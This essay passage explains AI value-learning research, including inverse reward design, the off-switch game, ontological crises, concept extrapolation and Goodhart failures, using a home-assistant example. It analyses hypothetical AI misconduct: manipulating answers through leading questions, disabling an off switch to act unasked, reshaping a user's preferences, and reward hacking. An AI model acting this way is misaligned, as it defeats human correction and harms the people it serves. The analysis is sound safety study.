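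The method still worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each cell. Both robots did much worse when the designer rewarded the output of a classifier that sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot went wrong because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The inferring robot's task was harder because it had to work out the reward from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which don't relate to the raw numbers in a simple way. The home assistant's smile detector is similar, since it reduces everything on the woman's face to one category before any reasoning about values begins.

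Inferring the uncertainty isn't enough to make an agent cautious. An agent that maximises expected reward, and can't learn any more about the reward, behaves exactly as if it were certain that the average of the possible rewards was correct. The robot avoided lava because it planned for the worst of the rewards it considered plausible. Planning this way also makes it avoid good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using the uncertainty to ask the designer questions would be better.

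*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several rewards. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the agent treats them all as evidence about a single true reward. The company could write one score for ordinary days, another for days when the woman is ill and a third for days of mourning, without finding one formula that suits them all. The researchers report that this took designers less effort and gave better results.

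### A person who teaches and a robot that learns

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour earns close to the most reward possible. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in using it to give a robot its values. First, a robot that watches people get their coffee and adopts their reward function will try to get coffee for itself instead of making it for them. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where she keeps the spare supplies.

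Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead propose a game for a person and a robot. Only the person knows θ, the numbers that specify her reward function. On each turn, both see the state of the world and choose an action, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Because they share this reward, the robot always tries to get *her* what she wants, and she has a reason to teach it. After each turn, the robot updates its probabilities for θ based on what she did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs to track only these probabilities and the current state to play its part in the best joint strategy.

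In their example, the person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She first makes two items of her choice. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

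Making one of each is better than making only staples whenever 1 + 50 > 92 × (1 − θ), or θ > 41/92. The same calculation for paperclips gives θ < 51/92. She should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes she is acting alone will misread her preferences.

The researchers also simulated a person guiding a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. Demonstrations designed for teaching worked better than ones that collected the most reward, because they visited several good areas instead of staying at the best one. The robot learned most when it modeled her as fairly but not perfectly rational.

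The woman in the home assistant's case might turn down a clip she would mildly enjoy, so that the assistant doesn't start playing clips every afternoon. If the assistant read her refusal as a simple choice, it would conclude that she dislikes comedy, when she was teaching it not to play clips too often.

These games are hard to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a method that is exponentially faster and doesn't require the person to be fully rational. This let them solve larger games, in which the simulated person taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. But the best joint strategy assumes that both players have coordinated in advance, and an elderly woman, for example, is unlikely to have studied how her assistant draws its conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues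 admit that such coordination is infeasible.

### When the home assistant should ask

Suppose the assistant has two hypotheses about what is good, contentment (H1) and smiling (H2), and assigns H1 a probability of 70%. It can talk to the woman, fit a device that forces her face into a smile, or ask her which hypothesis is right. Asking reduces value by 1 because it bothers her, and we assume for now that her answer is correct.

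| Action | Value if H1 is true | Value if H2 is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8 | 2 | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 |
| Device | −50 | 10 | 0.7 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10 = −32 |
| Ask, then take the better action | 8 − 1 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 9 = 7.6 |

The assistant asks. If it had treated the more likely hypothesis as certain, it would have started a conversation without asking anything.

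The assistant's reason for asking is a little unsettling. It asks only because she might confirm H2, in which case it would switch from conversation to the device and gain 8. If she confirms H1, it talks to her, as it would have done without asking, because the −50 rules out the device unless H1 is very unlikely. It therefore asks as long as 8 × P(H2) is greater than the 1 it loses by asking, and stops once P(H1) passes 0.875. When P(H1) is below 1/58, or about 1.7%, it fits the device without asking. Even if the assistant is uncertain, the company still has to think about which hypotheses to include.

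The assistant might also influence the answer. Suppose it can word the question so that she always says "smiling", and its rule is to believe whatever she says. The leading question is then worth 10 − 1 = 9, more than the honest one. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents that learn values have a motive to steer their own learning, and describes an "indifferent" agent that lacks it. Consistent use of probabilities also removes the motive here, because an assistant that knows she would say "smiling" whether or not H1 is true learns nothing from the answer. P(H1) stays at 0.7, and the leading question is worth only 6.2 − 1 = 5.2.

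### What happens when the agent becomes confident

One objection is that the assistant's deference is temporary, since it stops asking once it has enough evidence to push P(H1) past 0.875. Stopping is sensible if its confidence is justified, because another question would annoy the woman more than it helped her. But people most need to be able to correct an agent when it is confident and wrong.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a simple version of the problem. A robot has an action in mind whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. It can act without permission, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off. A rational person allows it exactly when U is positive. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

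Δ = the smaller of E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

where E means the expected value. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the assistant wants to block the woman's evening calls so that she sleeps longer. It thinks this has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Blocking the calls without permission is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Proposing it is worth 8, because she will refuse if it is a bad idea. If the assistant were 99% sure that it is a good idea, acting without permission would be worth 9.7 and proposing 9.9. The advantage of proposing would shrink from 4 to 0.2, but the assistant would still propose.

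This changes if she makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whether the idea is good or bad. At 80% confidence, proposing is worth 6.8, still well above the 4 for acting directly. At 99% confidence, proposing is worth 8.89, less than the 9.7 for acting directly, so the assistant blocks her calls without asking.

For a robot whose beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the general result is

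Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how strongly her chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits if it is uncertain enough and her decisions are informative enough to make up for her mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that the robot sometimes shouldn't wait. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

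Later work also addresses human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot must estimate the person's preferences from what she communicates. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty may not be enough, though, as the assistant that was 99% sure shows.

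Designers might try to keep an agent easy to correct by making it more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. An assistant that asked before making each cup of tea would be easy to correct, but its user would probably switch it off.

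They also note that her decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot could learn the same thing from her diary, it might disable the switch, read the diary and decide for itself. I think this is the main limit of the result. Uncertainty makes an agent value information, but it protects a person's control only while she is the best source of that information.

### When every hypothesis in the pool is false

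Suppose the woman's days are really made good by deciding things for herself, but nobody put this hypothesis in the pool. When she gets her own way she is usually calm and seldom grinning, so H1 predicts her evening ratings slightly better than H2 does. If H1 gives each evening's rating a probability of 0.6 and H2 gives it 0.5, each evening multiplies the odds in favour of H1 by 1.2. The odds start at 7 to 3 and pass 7 to 1 on the seventh evening, when the assistant stops asking. After 20 evenings it is about 99% sure of H1, and it will make her decisions for her whenever this keeps her content.

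The assistant has calculated correctly, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses in the pool with one another, so a wrong hypothesis can come out as the most probable by being slightly less wrong than the rest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in *Inverse Reward Design* that their method can't be expected to work unless the agent starts by giving some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If their robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, for example, probably none of the simple rewards it considers would be close enough.

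One reply is to reserve some probability for "none of these". In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, the agent knows there are things it doesn't know, and it can value further information without having any idea what it will learn. Suppose the company permanently reserves 15% for an unknown hypothesis, and estimates that discovering it would improve the assistant's choice by 8 points. Asking is then worth at least 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 points to the assistant, more than the 1 point it loses by asking, so it keeps asking. But the company has to make up both numbers. An unknown hypothesis makes no predictions, so ordinary evidence can't show whether 15% is too much or too little. The company could at least watch for poor predictions from H1 and H2. If a simple average of the woman's past ratings forecasts the next one better than either hypothesis does, both are probably missing something.

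Another reply is to let the agent refine its values as it goes. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower the expected utility of a rational decision-maker. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a similar result for thinking more carefully about one's values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and neither sees sharing it as better than fighting over it. They then realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so "sharing" could mean a division that suits both or one that suits neither.

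The assistant could similarly divide "conversation" into talking to the assistant and talking to a friend. If the original value of 6.2 was an average of 3.4 and 9, it can now choose the option worth 9. Looking more closely tends to help because the agent can take the better of the new options. However, London and Mohseni assume that every finer description already exists in the space of possibilities. Their result gives an agent a reason to look for a better account of its values, but a program that knows only H1 and H2 still needs some way to think of a third.

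### Learning how to interpret the answers

Each of these designs also relies on a rule that connects the evidence to what is good. Yudkowsky's agent needs the rate at which programmers approve of bad actions, inverse reward design needs β, and the cooperative game needs a model of how people act on their preferences. If the designers fix such a rule in advance, an unlearned assumption takes the place of the older approach's axiom.

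The assumption that the woman's answer reveals the truth shows how much can depend on this. Suppose contentment is what matters, but 5% of the time she says "I like to smile", meaning that she likes having something to smile about. The assistant takes her literally and fits the device. The true expected value of asking is now

0.7 × (0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × (−50)) + 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 5.57

This is lower than the 6.2 for simply talking to her. An assistant that assumes perfect answers still expects 7.6 from asking, so it asks. With these numbers, asking is a mistake if the assistant misunderstands her in this way more than about 3.4% of the time.

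In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, the AI alignment theorist Abram Demski argues that uncertainty about values is the standard response to Goodhart's law, but that designers then need a criterion for learning values well, which they can't specify perfectly either. He proposes that the agent treat no level of feedback as final. It should learn what is good, how to learn what is good, how to judge that learning, and so on.

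For example, a nurse might tell the assistant that she rates days harshly at the end of a night shift. Her comment changes what all her earlier ratings mean, though it isn't a judgement about any particular day. Another nurse might then say that her colleague is too hard on herself and that the ratings are fine, which is feedback about how to interpret the first nurse's comment. People can't give feedback at endless levels, so Demski wants the assistant to apply lessons from one level to others. If it learns that tired people give unreliable ratings, it should also be more careful with what tired people say about ratings.

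People may not be good at this kind of feedback, because when they think about abstract rules they often overlook things they would notice at once in a concrete case. Learning at every level may also be unnecessary if an agent can acquire a good enough idea of what it means to be helpful. Demski's proposal is more a research agenda than a working design, and he says an early attempt to formalise it failed to meet two of his requirements.

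The agent also needs starting assumptions. If the assistant initially treats all complaints as noise, it will treat a complaint about this as noise too. Demski's approach can make the starting assumptions open to correction, but they still determine which corrections the agent accepts at first.

### Uncertainty in trained reward models

In chatbot training, unlike in these designs, engineers usually freeze the reward model before they train the policy, so the policy can't ask questions or learn more about the reward. As with the robot and the lava, uncertainty then has no effect unless the engineers make the score depend on it.

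A common way to keep the agent uncertain is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and lower an answer's score when they disagree. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues found that this reduced gaming compared with using a single model. The same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that it reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it, because all the models sometimes made the same mistake. Groups of models that had been pretrained separately did better than groups that differed only in their later training on human preferences. This fits the more recent finding that reward models built from Llama and Gemma still reward different values after identical preference training.

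In 2025, Wangtao Sun and colleagues had a single reward model produce a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They reported that the policy kept improving for longer before it began to exploit the reward.

These results suggest that representing uncertainty helps in practice, but mainly with errors that show up as disagreement or a wide range of scores.

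## Extending a learned value to states nobody has experienced

If a new situation misleads all the reward models in the same way, they won't disagree, so disagreement can't be used to detect the error. Suppose the woman's daughter suggests that her mother move to a supported flat in another city. The woman has never lived there and the nurses have never rated a day there, so the assistant has to extend what it learned about her at home.

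### Predicting how a life would feel

Sotala gives the example of American property law, which traditionally gave landowners control of the air above their land without any upper limit. The arrival of aeroplanes raised the question of whether landowners could forbid flights over their land. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The new limit seems reasonable because landowners lost little and air travel became possible. But a record showing only that landowners prefer to control the air couldn't support that judgement, because it leaves out why they prefer it.

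When the agent is unsure about a scenario, Sotala suggests that it predict how much reward the person would get from living in it. This follows from his definition of values as concepts that past rewards have made attractive. In the case of the flat, the assistant might know that the woman sleeps badly after quiet days, is happier around her grandchildren and hates lifts. It could then estimate how she would feel on an ordinary day there, which may differ from her first reaction to the idea.

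The trouble is that the person is part of the scenario. If x stands for her circumstances and r for the way her brain turns circumstances into reward, the agent is looking for

the pair (x, r) with the highest r(x)

Suppose the assistant can change only x. Staying at home scores 6 out of 10 and the flat scores 7, so it recommends the flat. Now suppose it can also change r, with an implant that makes everything feel wonderful. Every x then scores 10, even an empty room. Being able to change r never lowers the best available score, because the assistant can leave r alone. It raises that score whenever ordinary life falls short of the most pleasure a brain can feel, which is nearly always. Altering her will therefore nearly always score highest, even if the predictions are perfectly accurate.

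Sotala's safeguard is a second test, inspired partly by Paul Christiano's idea of agents that do what a person would approve of. The agent treats its own intervention as one more scenario and predicts whether the person, with her present values, would approve of it. If she wouldn't approve of having her brain rewritten, the agent may not rewrite it. Her satisfaction afterwards no longer matters, so the implant fails the test and the flat may pass.

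The safeguard is weaker against gradual change. Suppose the woman would accept any change that cut her calls to friends by up to a tenth from the level she was used to. After twenty cuts of a tenth, she would make about 12% as many calls as before (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). She would have approved each cut by the values she held at the time, but at the start she would have refused the total reduction.

The assistant could instead judge the whole plan by the values she has today. This would stop the drift, but it could also rule out changes she would later be glad of. For example, someone newly widowed may be appalled by the thought of enjoying life again within a year. Sotala wants a learner to follow values as they change and to warn people about choices they will predictably regret, so future values must count for something, though he doesn't specify how much.

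### When the agent's model of the world changes

A learned value can also stop working when the agent adopts a better model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose goals refer to things in their *ontology*, the objects and states in their model. If the agent replaces its model, the goal may refer to nothing in the new one, and the agent has to translate the goal before it can plan.

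Soares illustrates this with an agent trained to make diamond. Its programmers label each example outcome by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the agent's model of the world. The agent then works out nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but has no separate entry for atoms, so the tool finds no carbon.

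Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure of the new model. Plan A makes a thousand diamonds if the new model is right and none if the old one is. Plan B makes one diamond, and only if the old model is right. The tool counts zero diamonds in every outcome the new model describes, so plan A scores 0 and plan B scores 0.000001 × 1. The agent picks plan B, even though it is almost certain that plan B will make no diamonds.

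De Blanc's remedy is to match the structure of the two models. For each state s in the new model, a table φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state s′. The translated goal is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) × U_old(s′), summed over the old states s′

A second table translates from old to new. A program searches for the pair of tables that lets each model reproduce the other as closely as possible. It translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict what an action would do, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares the two models' predictions of what the agent's sensors will show.

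He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places. The goal survived because only the right-hand end had any value. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the new middle place would have been worth about half as much as the second, even though nobody had chosen that value.

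De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The search also got stuck on several different answers, and he reports the best of ten runs.

A translation between models might get value wrong even if their structures match perfectly. Suppose the assistant's first model counts the woman as having company when another person is in the room. A later model includes video calls, recorded messages and chatbots. In this model, an evening with a chatbot may play much the same part as a visit from a friend, because in both cases she talks, smiles and rates the day higher. A translation based on structure alone could therefore count the chatbot as company. This case is harder than diamond, where chemists agree that an atom with six protons is carbon, because no discovery about chatbots will settle whether they are company.

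Soares suggests that an agent with a better model could go back to its training data and work out again what the labels referred to. He considers this promising but thinks it needs new ideas, particularly about models that describe the world at several levels at once, as people do when they think about both rings and atoms.

### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, argues that values are harder to carry into a new model than facts are. As their models changed, scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force. But an agent told to avoid human suffering can't discard the concept of suffering just because it is missing from the agent's new model of the brain. The agent has to redefine the concept, and Armstrong thinks this involves moral choices that can't be made from observation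 alone.

Stuart Armstrong uses *concept extrapolation* to mean extending a concept safely from a narrow setting to a wider one. He discussed it in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), while he was working on it at Aligned AI, a company he co-founded.

In 2022, Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a benchmark that turns part of the smiley-face dispute into an experiment. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always carry "SAD", so a program that reads the word and one that recognises smiles both fit every label. The unlabelled images also include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". The task is to learn both classifiers so that a person can choose the intended one, which is more useful than having them label one odd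 picture.

The labels fit four rules, because each of the two conflicting kinds of image could count as happy or not. "Happy" could mean the word, the smile, either one, or both together. An algorithm that returns only the first two rules therefore needs a bias towards separate features over combinations.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe an algorithm, DivDis, that has such a bias. In their running example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could go by the animal or by the background. DivDis trains one neural network with several outputs, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Training reduces

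errors on labelled images + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × skew in each head's answers

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms matter. *Mutual information* measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's, and DivDis calculates it on the unlabelled images. The last term stops a head from giving the same answer to everything. DivDis then asks a person to label the images on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. A picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose between animal and background. When a misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, DivDis with 4 new labels did better than two standard ways of retraining a network with 128.

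Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement, because a head that reversed every answer of another head would always disagree with it while relying on the same feature. But their penalty causes another problem. Suppose "HAPPY" and "SAD" are equally common, as are smiling and unsmiling faces, and a share m of the unlabelled images are conflicts. A perfect word reader and a perfect smile detector then have mutual information of

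1 + m log₂ m + (1 − m) log₂ (1 − m) bits

The mutual information between the two classifiers' predictions is zero when half the images are conflicts, so the correct pair incurs no penalty. With 10% conflicts it is 0.53 bits, and training pushes the classifiers away from the correct answer. If every image is a conflict, it is one bit. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports results that fit this calculation. DivDis found the true rule when the two features were balanced in the unlabelled data, but missed it when they were inversely correlated.

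Aligned AI wanted a method that works when the word and the expression rarely conflict. Its algorithm, unpublished at the time, scored 0.925 with 10% conflicts and averaged 0.903 over conflict shares from 0 to 30%. A program that used the word for both tasks would score 0.75, because it would get every word right but only half the expressions. These are a company's results on its own benchmark, but they suggest that a program can separate two features that nearly always occur together.

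The company then tried the idea on an agent in the video game CoinRun. In the training levels the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When the coin is somewhere else, ordinary agents tend to run past it to the wall. Aligned AI's agent explored the new levels without receiving any reward and worked out both possible goals. The company compared its agent and an ordinary one with a baseline agent that simply moves right. By the company's figures, its agent's advantage over the baseline was twice the ordinary agent's when it pursued both goals, and more than four times the ordinary agent's once a person had told it which goal was correct. Fortune (2023) reported that the agent needed 50 examples with the coin in different places.

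Aligned AI also recreated the story of the army's tank photographs, and Armstrong says the algorithm distinguished tanks from darkness. He now thinks a well-trained image model could probably pass the same test because it has seen so many tanks and forests. Passing would therefore not show how the model handles unfamiliar pictures.

In August 2026, he proposed a research programme with three steps. The agent should notice when a situation is new in a way that matters to its values, choose the features that bear on the decision, and then make a decision and keep criticising and improving it. He admits that treating all this as one problem is a judgement call. The demonstrations still depend on examples from the new setting. Aligned AI's eventual aim was to work from a single image, or even from one the program had predicted but not yet seen. The home assistant would need something like this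 to ask about comedy evenings before it had arranged any.

### When the person changes too

People adapt to new circumstances. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues compared the everyday moods of kidney patients on dialysis with those of healthy people and found little difference, although the healthy people had expected the patients to be much less happy. An agent that accurately simulated life on dialysis would therefore contradict most people's forecasts of it. This is a point in favour of Sotala's method, but it leaves open whether a patient who has adapted to that life is a better judge of it than someone who has never had to adapt to it.

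In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the usual method of imagining each outcome and picking the best fails for some choices. These choices involve a *transformative experience*, which teaches a person something she couldn't have learned otherwise and also changes what she cares about. Paul's main real example is becoming a parent. She also imagines an offer to become a vampire, which all your friends have accepted and say they love, though becoming vampires has changed their tastes. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like. Critics reply that other people's reports can still be good evidence. They may be good evidence of how the new life feels, but they don't settle whether the old or the new preferences should count.

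*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, one reward function scores everything that happens. In the paper's model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the world. If no course of action is best by every reward function she could come to have, designers have to choose which of those functions count.

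Suppose the assistant must choose one plan for the woman's evenings and keep to it for four weeks. She is sociable now, but a week of comedy clips would turn her into a homebody who prefers clips to people. The other plans would leave her as she is. A week of outings is worth 10 to the sociable woman and −4 to the homebody. A week of clips is worth −10 to the sociable woman and 20 to the homebody. A week of watching a programme with her daughter over video is worth 3 to both, and leaving her alone is worth 0.

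| Plan | Judged by her present self | Judged by the homebody | Judged by whoever she is at the end | Judged each week by whoever she is then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outings | 40 | −16 | 40 | 40 |
| Clips | −40 | 80 | 80 | −10 + 3 × 20 = 50 |
| Programme with daughter | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Leave her alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her present preferences favour outings, while the preferences she ends up with favour clips. If she must prefer the plan to being left alone both as a sociable woman and as a homebody, only the programme with her daughter qualifies. Judging each week by her preferences at the time also selects clips, but only because the period is long enough. Over two weeks, outings would win by 20 to 10. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this last result for a simple class of cases. If changing the person permanently leads to a higher average reward, an agent that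 looks far enough ahead will change her.

Developers may adopt one of these standards without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks roughly follow the week-by-week standard. The usual way of training chatbots is closer to judging by the end, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. An agent that optimises a reward model learned in advance roughly follows the standard of the earlier self.

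Judging by the earlier self's preferences is often the safest of these options, but the results can be cruel. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates it and loses 10 points at every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him. The earlier self may also be one that nobody would want to preserve. If a man already believes in conspiracy theories when the assistant learns his preferences, it will supply him with more and draw him back if he starts to lose interest.

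Requiring every self to agree avoids these results but often permits very little. In the woman's case, the homebody vetoes the outings even though she will never exist unless the assistant creates her. One way to remove this veto is to weight each self by how likely the woman is to become it without the assistant. If she has a 5% chance of becoming a homebody anyway, outings score 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × (−16) = 37.2 and clips score −34. But if loneliness gives her a 60% chance of withdrawing without help, outings score 6.4 and clips score 32. The assistant would then choose clips, following the preferences she would have after a withdrawal it might have prevented.

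Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. They add that you can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. In another of their examples, a man loses 100 points the first time an assistant shows him a conspiracy theory, but he comes to believe it and gains 100 points each time after that. The same numbers could describe a man who is afraid to leave his house, hates the first walk his assistant talks him into, and enjoys every walk after that.

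## Calculating when optimising a proxy stops helping

Even if the company has decided whose preferences count, the woman's tastes aren't changing, and the sensors work and are free from tampering, the score only approximates how good her days are. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 might help her even if going from 0.8 to 0.9 harms her. The company would like to know beforehand where the harm begins, and since about 2018 researchers have worked out parts of the answer.

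### Four kinds of failure

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the failures that go under Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise in the proxy. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but by less than their height suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the shortfall. Suppose the woman's evening rating is the day's true value plus an independent random error that averages zero, and both follow bell curves. Then

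expected true value = average + (rating − average) × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of true value and N is the variance of the error. If her days average 6 and the two variances are equal, a day rated 9 is worth 7.5 on average. The company should discount high ratings, but a higher rating still means a better day on average. If noise like this were the only problem, the assistant could keep raising the score without doing harm.

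*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy was accurate. Suppose the company has records of weeks with up to three visits, and that n visits actually add 1.2n − 0.1n² points to the woman's week. A straight line of 0.9 points per visit fits those records to within 0.2 points. An assistant that uses the line to arrange 14 visits expects to add 12.6 points, but the visits exhaust the woman and leave her 2.8 points worse off than if she had none.

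In *causal* failure, the proxy correlates with true value but doesn't cause it. Suppose the woman goes out on 40% of days and wears her outdoor shoes only then. Those days are worth 7 and the others 5, for an average of 5.8, so a sensor in the shoes predicts good days well. If the assistant persuades her to put the shoes on every morning, the sensor will indicate a 7 every day, but she will still go out on only 40% of days and the average will still be 5.8.

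*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises *adversarial* failure as somebody else trying to game the chosen proxy. For example, a meal-delivery firm might discover that the assistant reorders from whichever supplier gets the biggest smile when the woman opens the box. The firm could then spend £2 less on the food and 20p on a joke inside the lid, and still keep the contract.

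The types of failure also need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* says regressional failure seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right amount by which to discount a proxy's score. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, since the relationship between the proxy and the goal can change sharply outside the familiar range. The afternoons of comedy clips are mainly a causal failure, because the clips make the woman smile without bringing her any company.

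### An example with three outputs

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) constructs a case small enough to work out by hand. A model can produce only three outputs, which for the home assistant could be three suggestions for an idle afternoon. The proxy is 0.6 times the true value plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which earned approval in the training data but has no real connection with quality.

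| Suggestion | Base probability | True value | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring a friend | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Listen to the radio | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Watch comedy clips | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the base policy, true value averages 0.743 and has a correlation of about 0.88 with the proxy. A company that checked the proxy against a sample of ordinary suggestions would probably be pleased with it, even though the clips have the highest proxy score and the lowest true value.

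Developers usually train a policy to raise the score while penalising it for moving away from the base policy. They measure the movement by *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = Σ new probability × ln(new probability / base probability)

The sum runs over all outputs, and the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the policy matches the base policy, and it grows quickly when the policy often produces outputs that the base policy rarely produced. The policy that best balances score and penalty multiplies each base probability by e^(b × proxy score), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The value of b is 1 divided by the weight of the penalty, so a larger b means harder optimisation.

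| b | Friend | Radio | Clips | Average proxy | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 20 | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 76.8% | under 0.1% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 31.0% | under 0.1% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

True value rises and then falls because the reweighting replaces the radio with the friend much faster than it replaces the friend with the clips. The friend scores 0.14 more than the radio, so the odds of friend against radio grow by a factor of e^(0.14b), which is about 16 at b = 20. The clips score only 0.02 more than the friend, so their odds against the friend grow by e^(0.02b), or about 1.5 at b = 20. At first, nearly all the change is from radio to friend, and each replacement improves the afternoon by 0.3. By about b = 29, where true value peaks at 0.862,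 hardly any radio is left. After that, the clips slowly replace the friend, and each replacement makes the afternoon worse by 0.5.

The average true value falls below the base policy's at about b = 121, and at b = 160 the clips become the most common suggestion. The average proxy score rises throughout, so the company couldn't find the turning point by watching that score.

Making the bad output rarer delays the failure, but the delay grows slowly. If the base policy suggested clips once in a million times, they would overtake the friend at about b = 655 instead of 160. Each further tenfold drop in their frequency adds only 115 to that value of b, but finding them by sampling the base policy then takes ten times as many samples.

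Gans chose the numbers so that the proxy would fail. The example proves that a high correlation under the base policy doesn't make hard optimisation safe, but it can't show how often a real proxy gives its top score to a bad output. A real language model has vastly more than three possible outputs, so there are more bad outputs that the proxy might overrate, but also more good outputs that might outscore them.

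### Proxies that are safe to raise in any way

The company might look for a proxy that rules this pattern out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if the agent has two available policies, A and B, such that

proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true value(A) > true value(B)

If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising the expected score never lowers expected true value. An unhackable proxy can still give the same expected score to policies whose expected true values differ.

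They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much.

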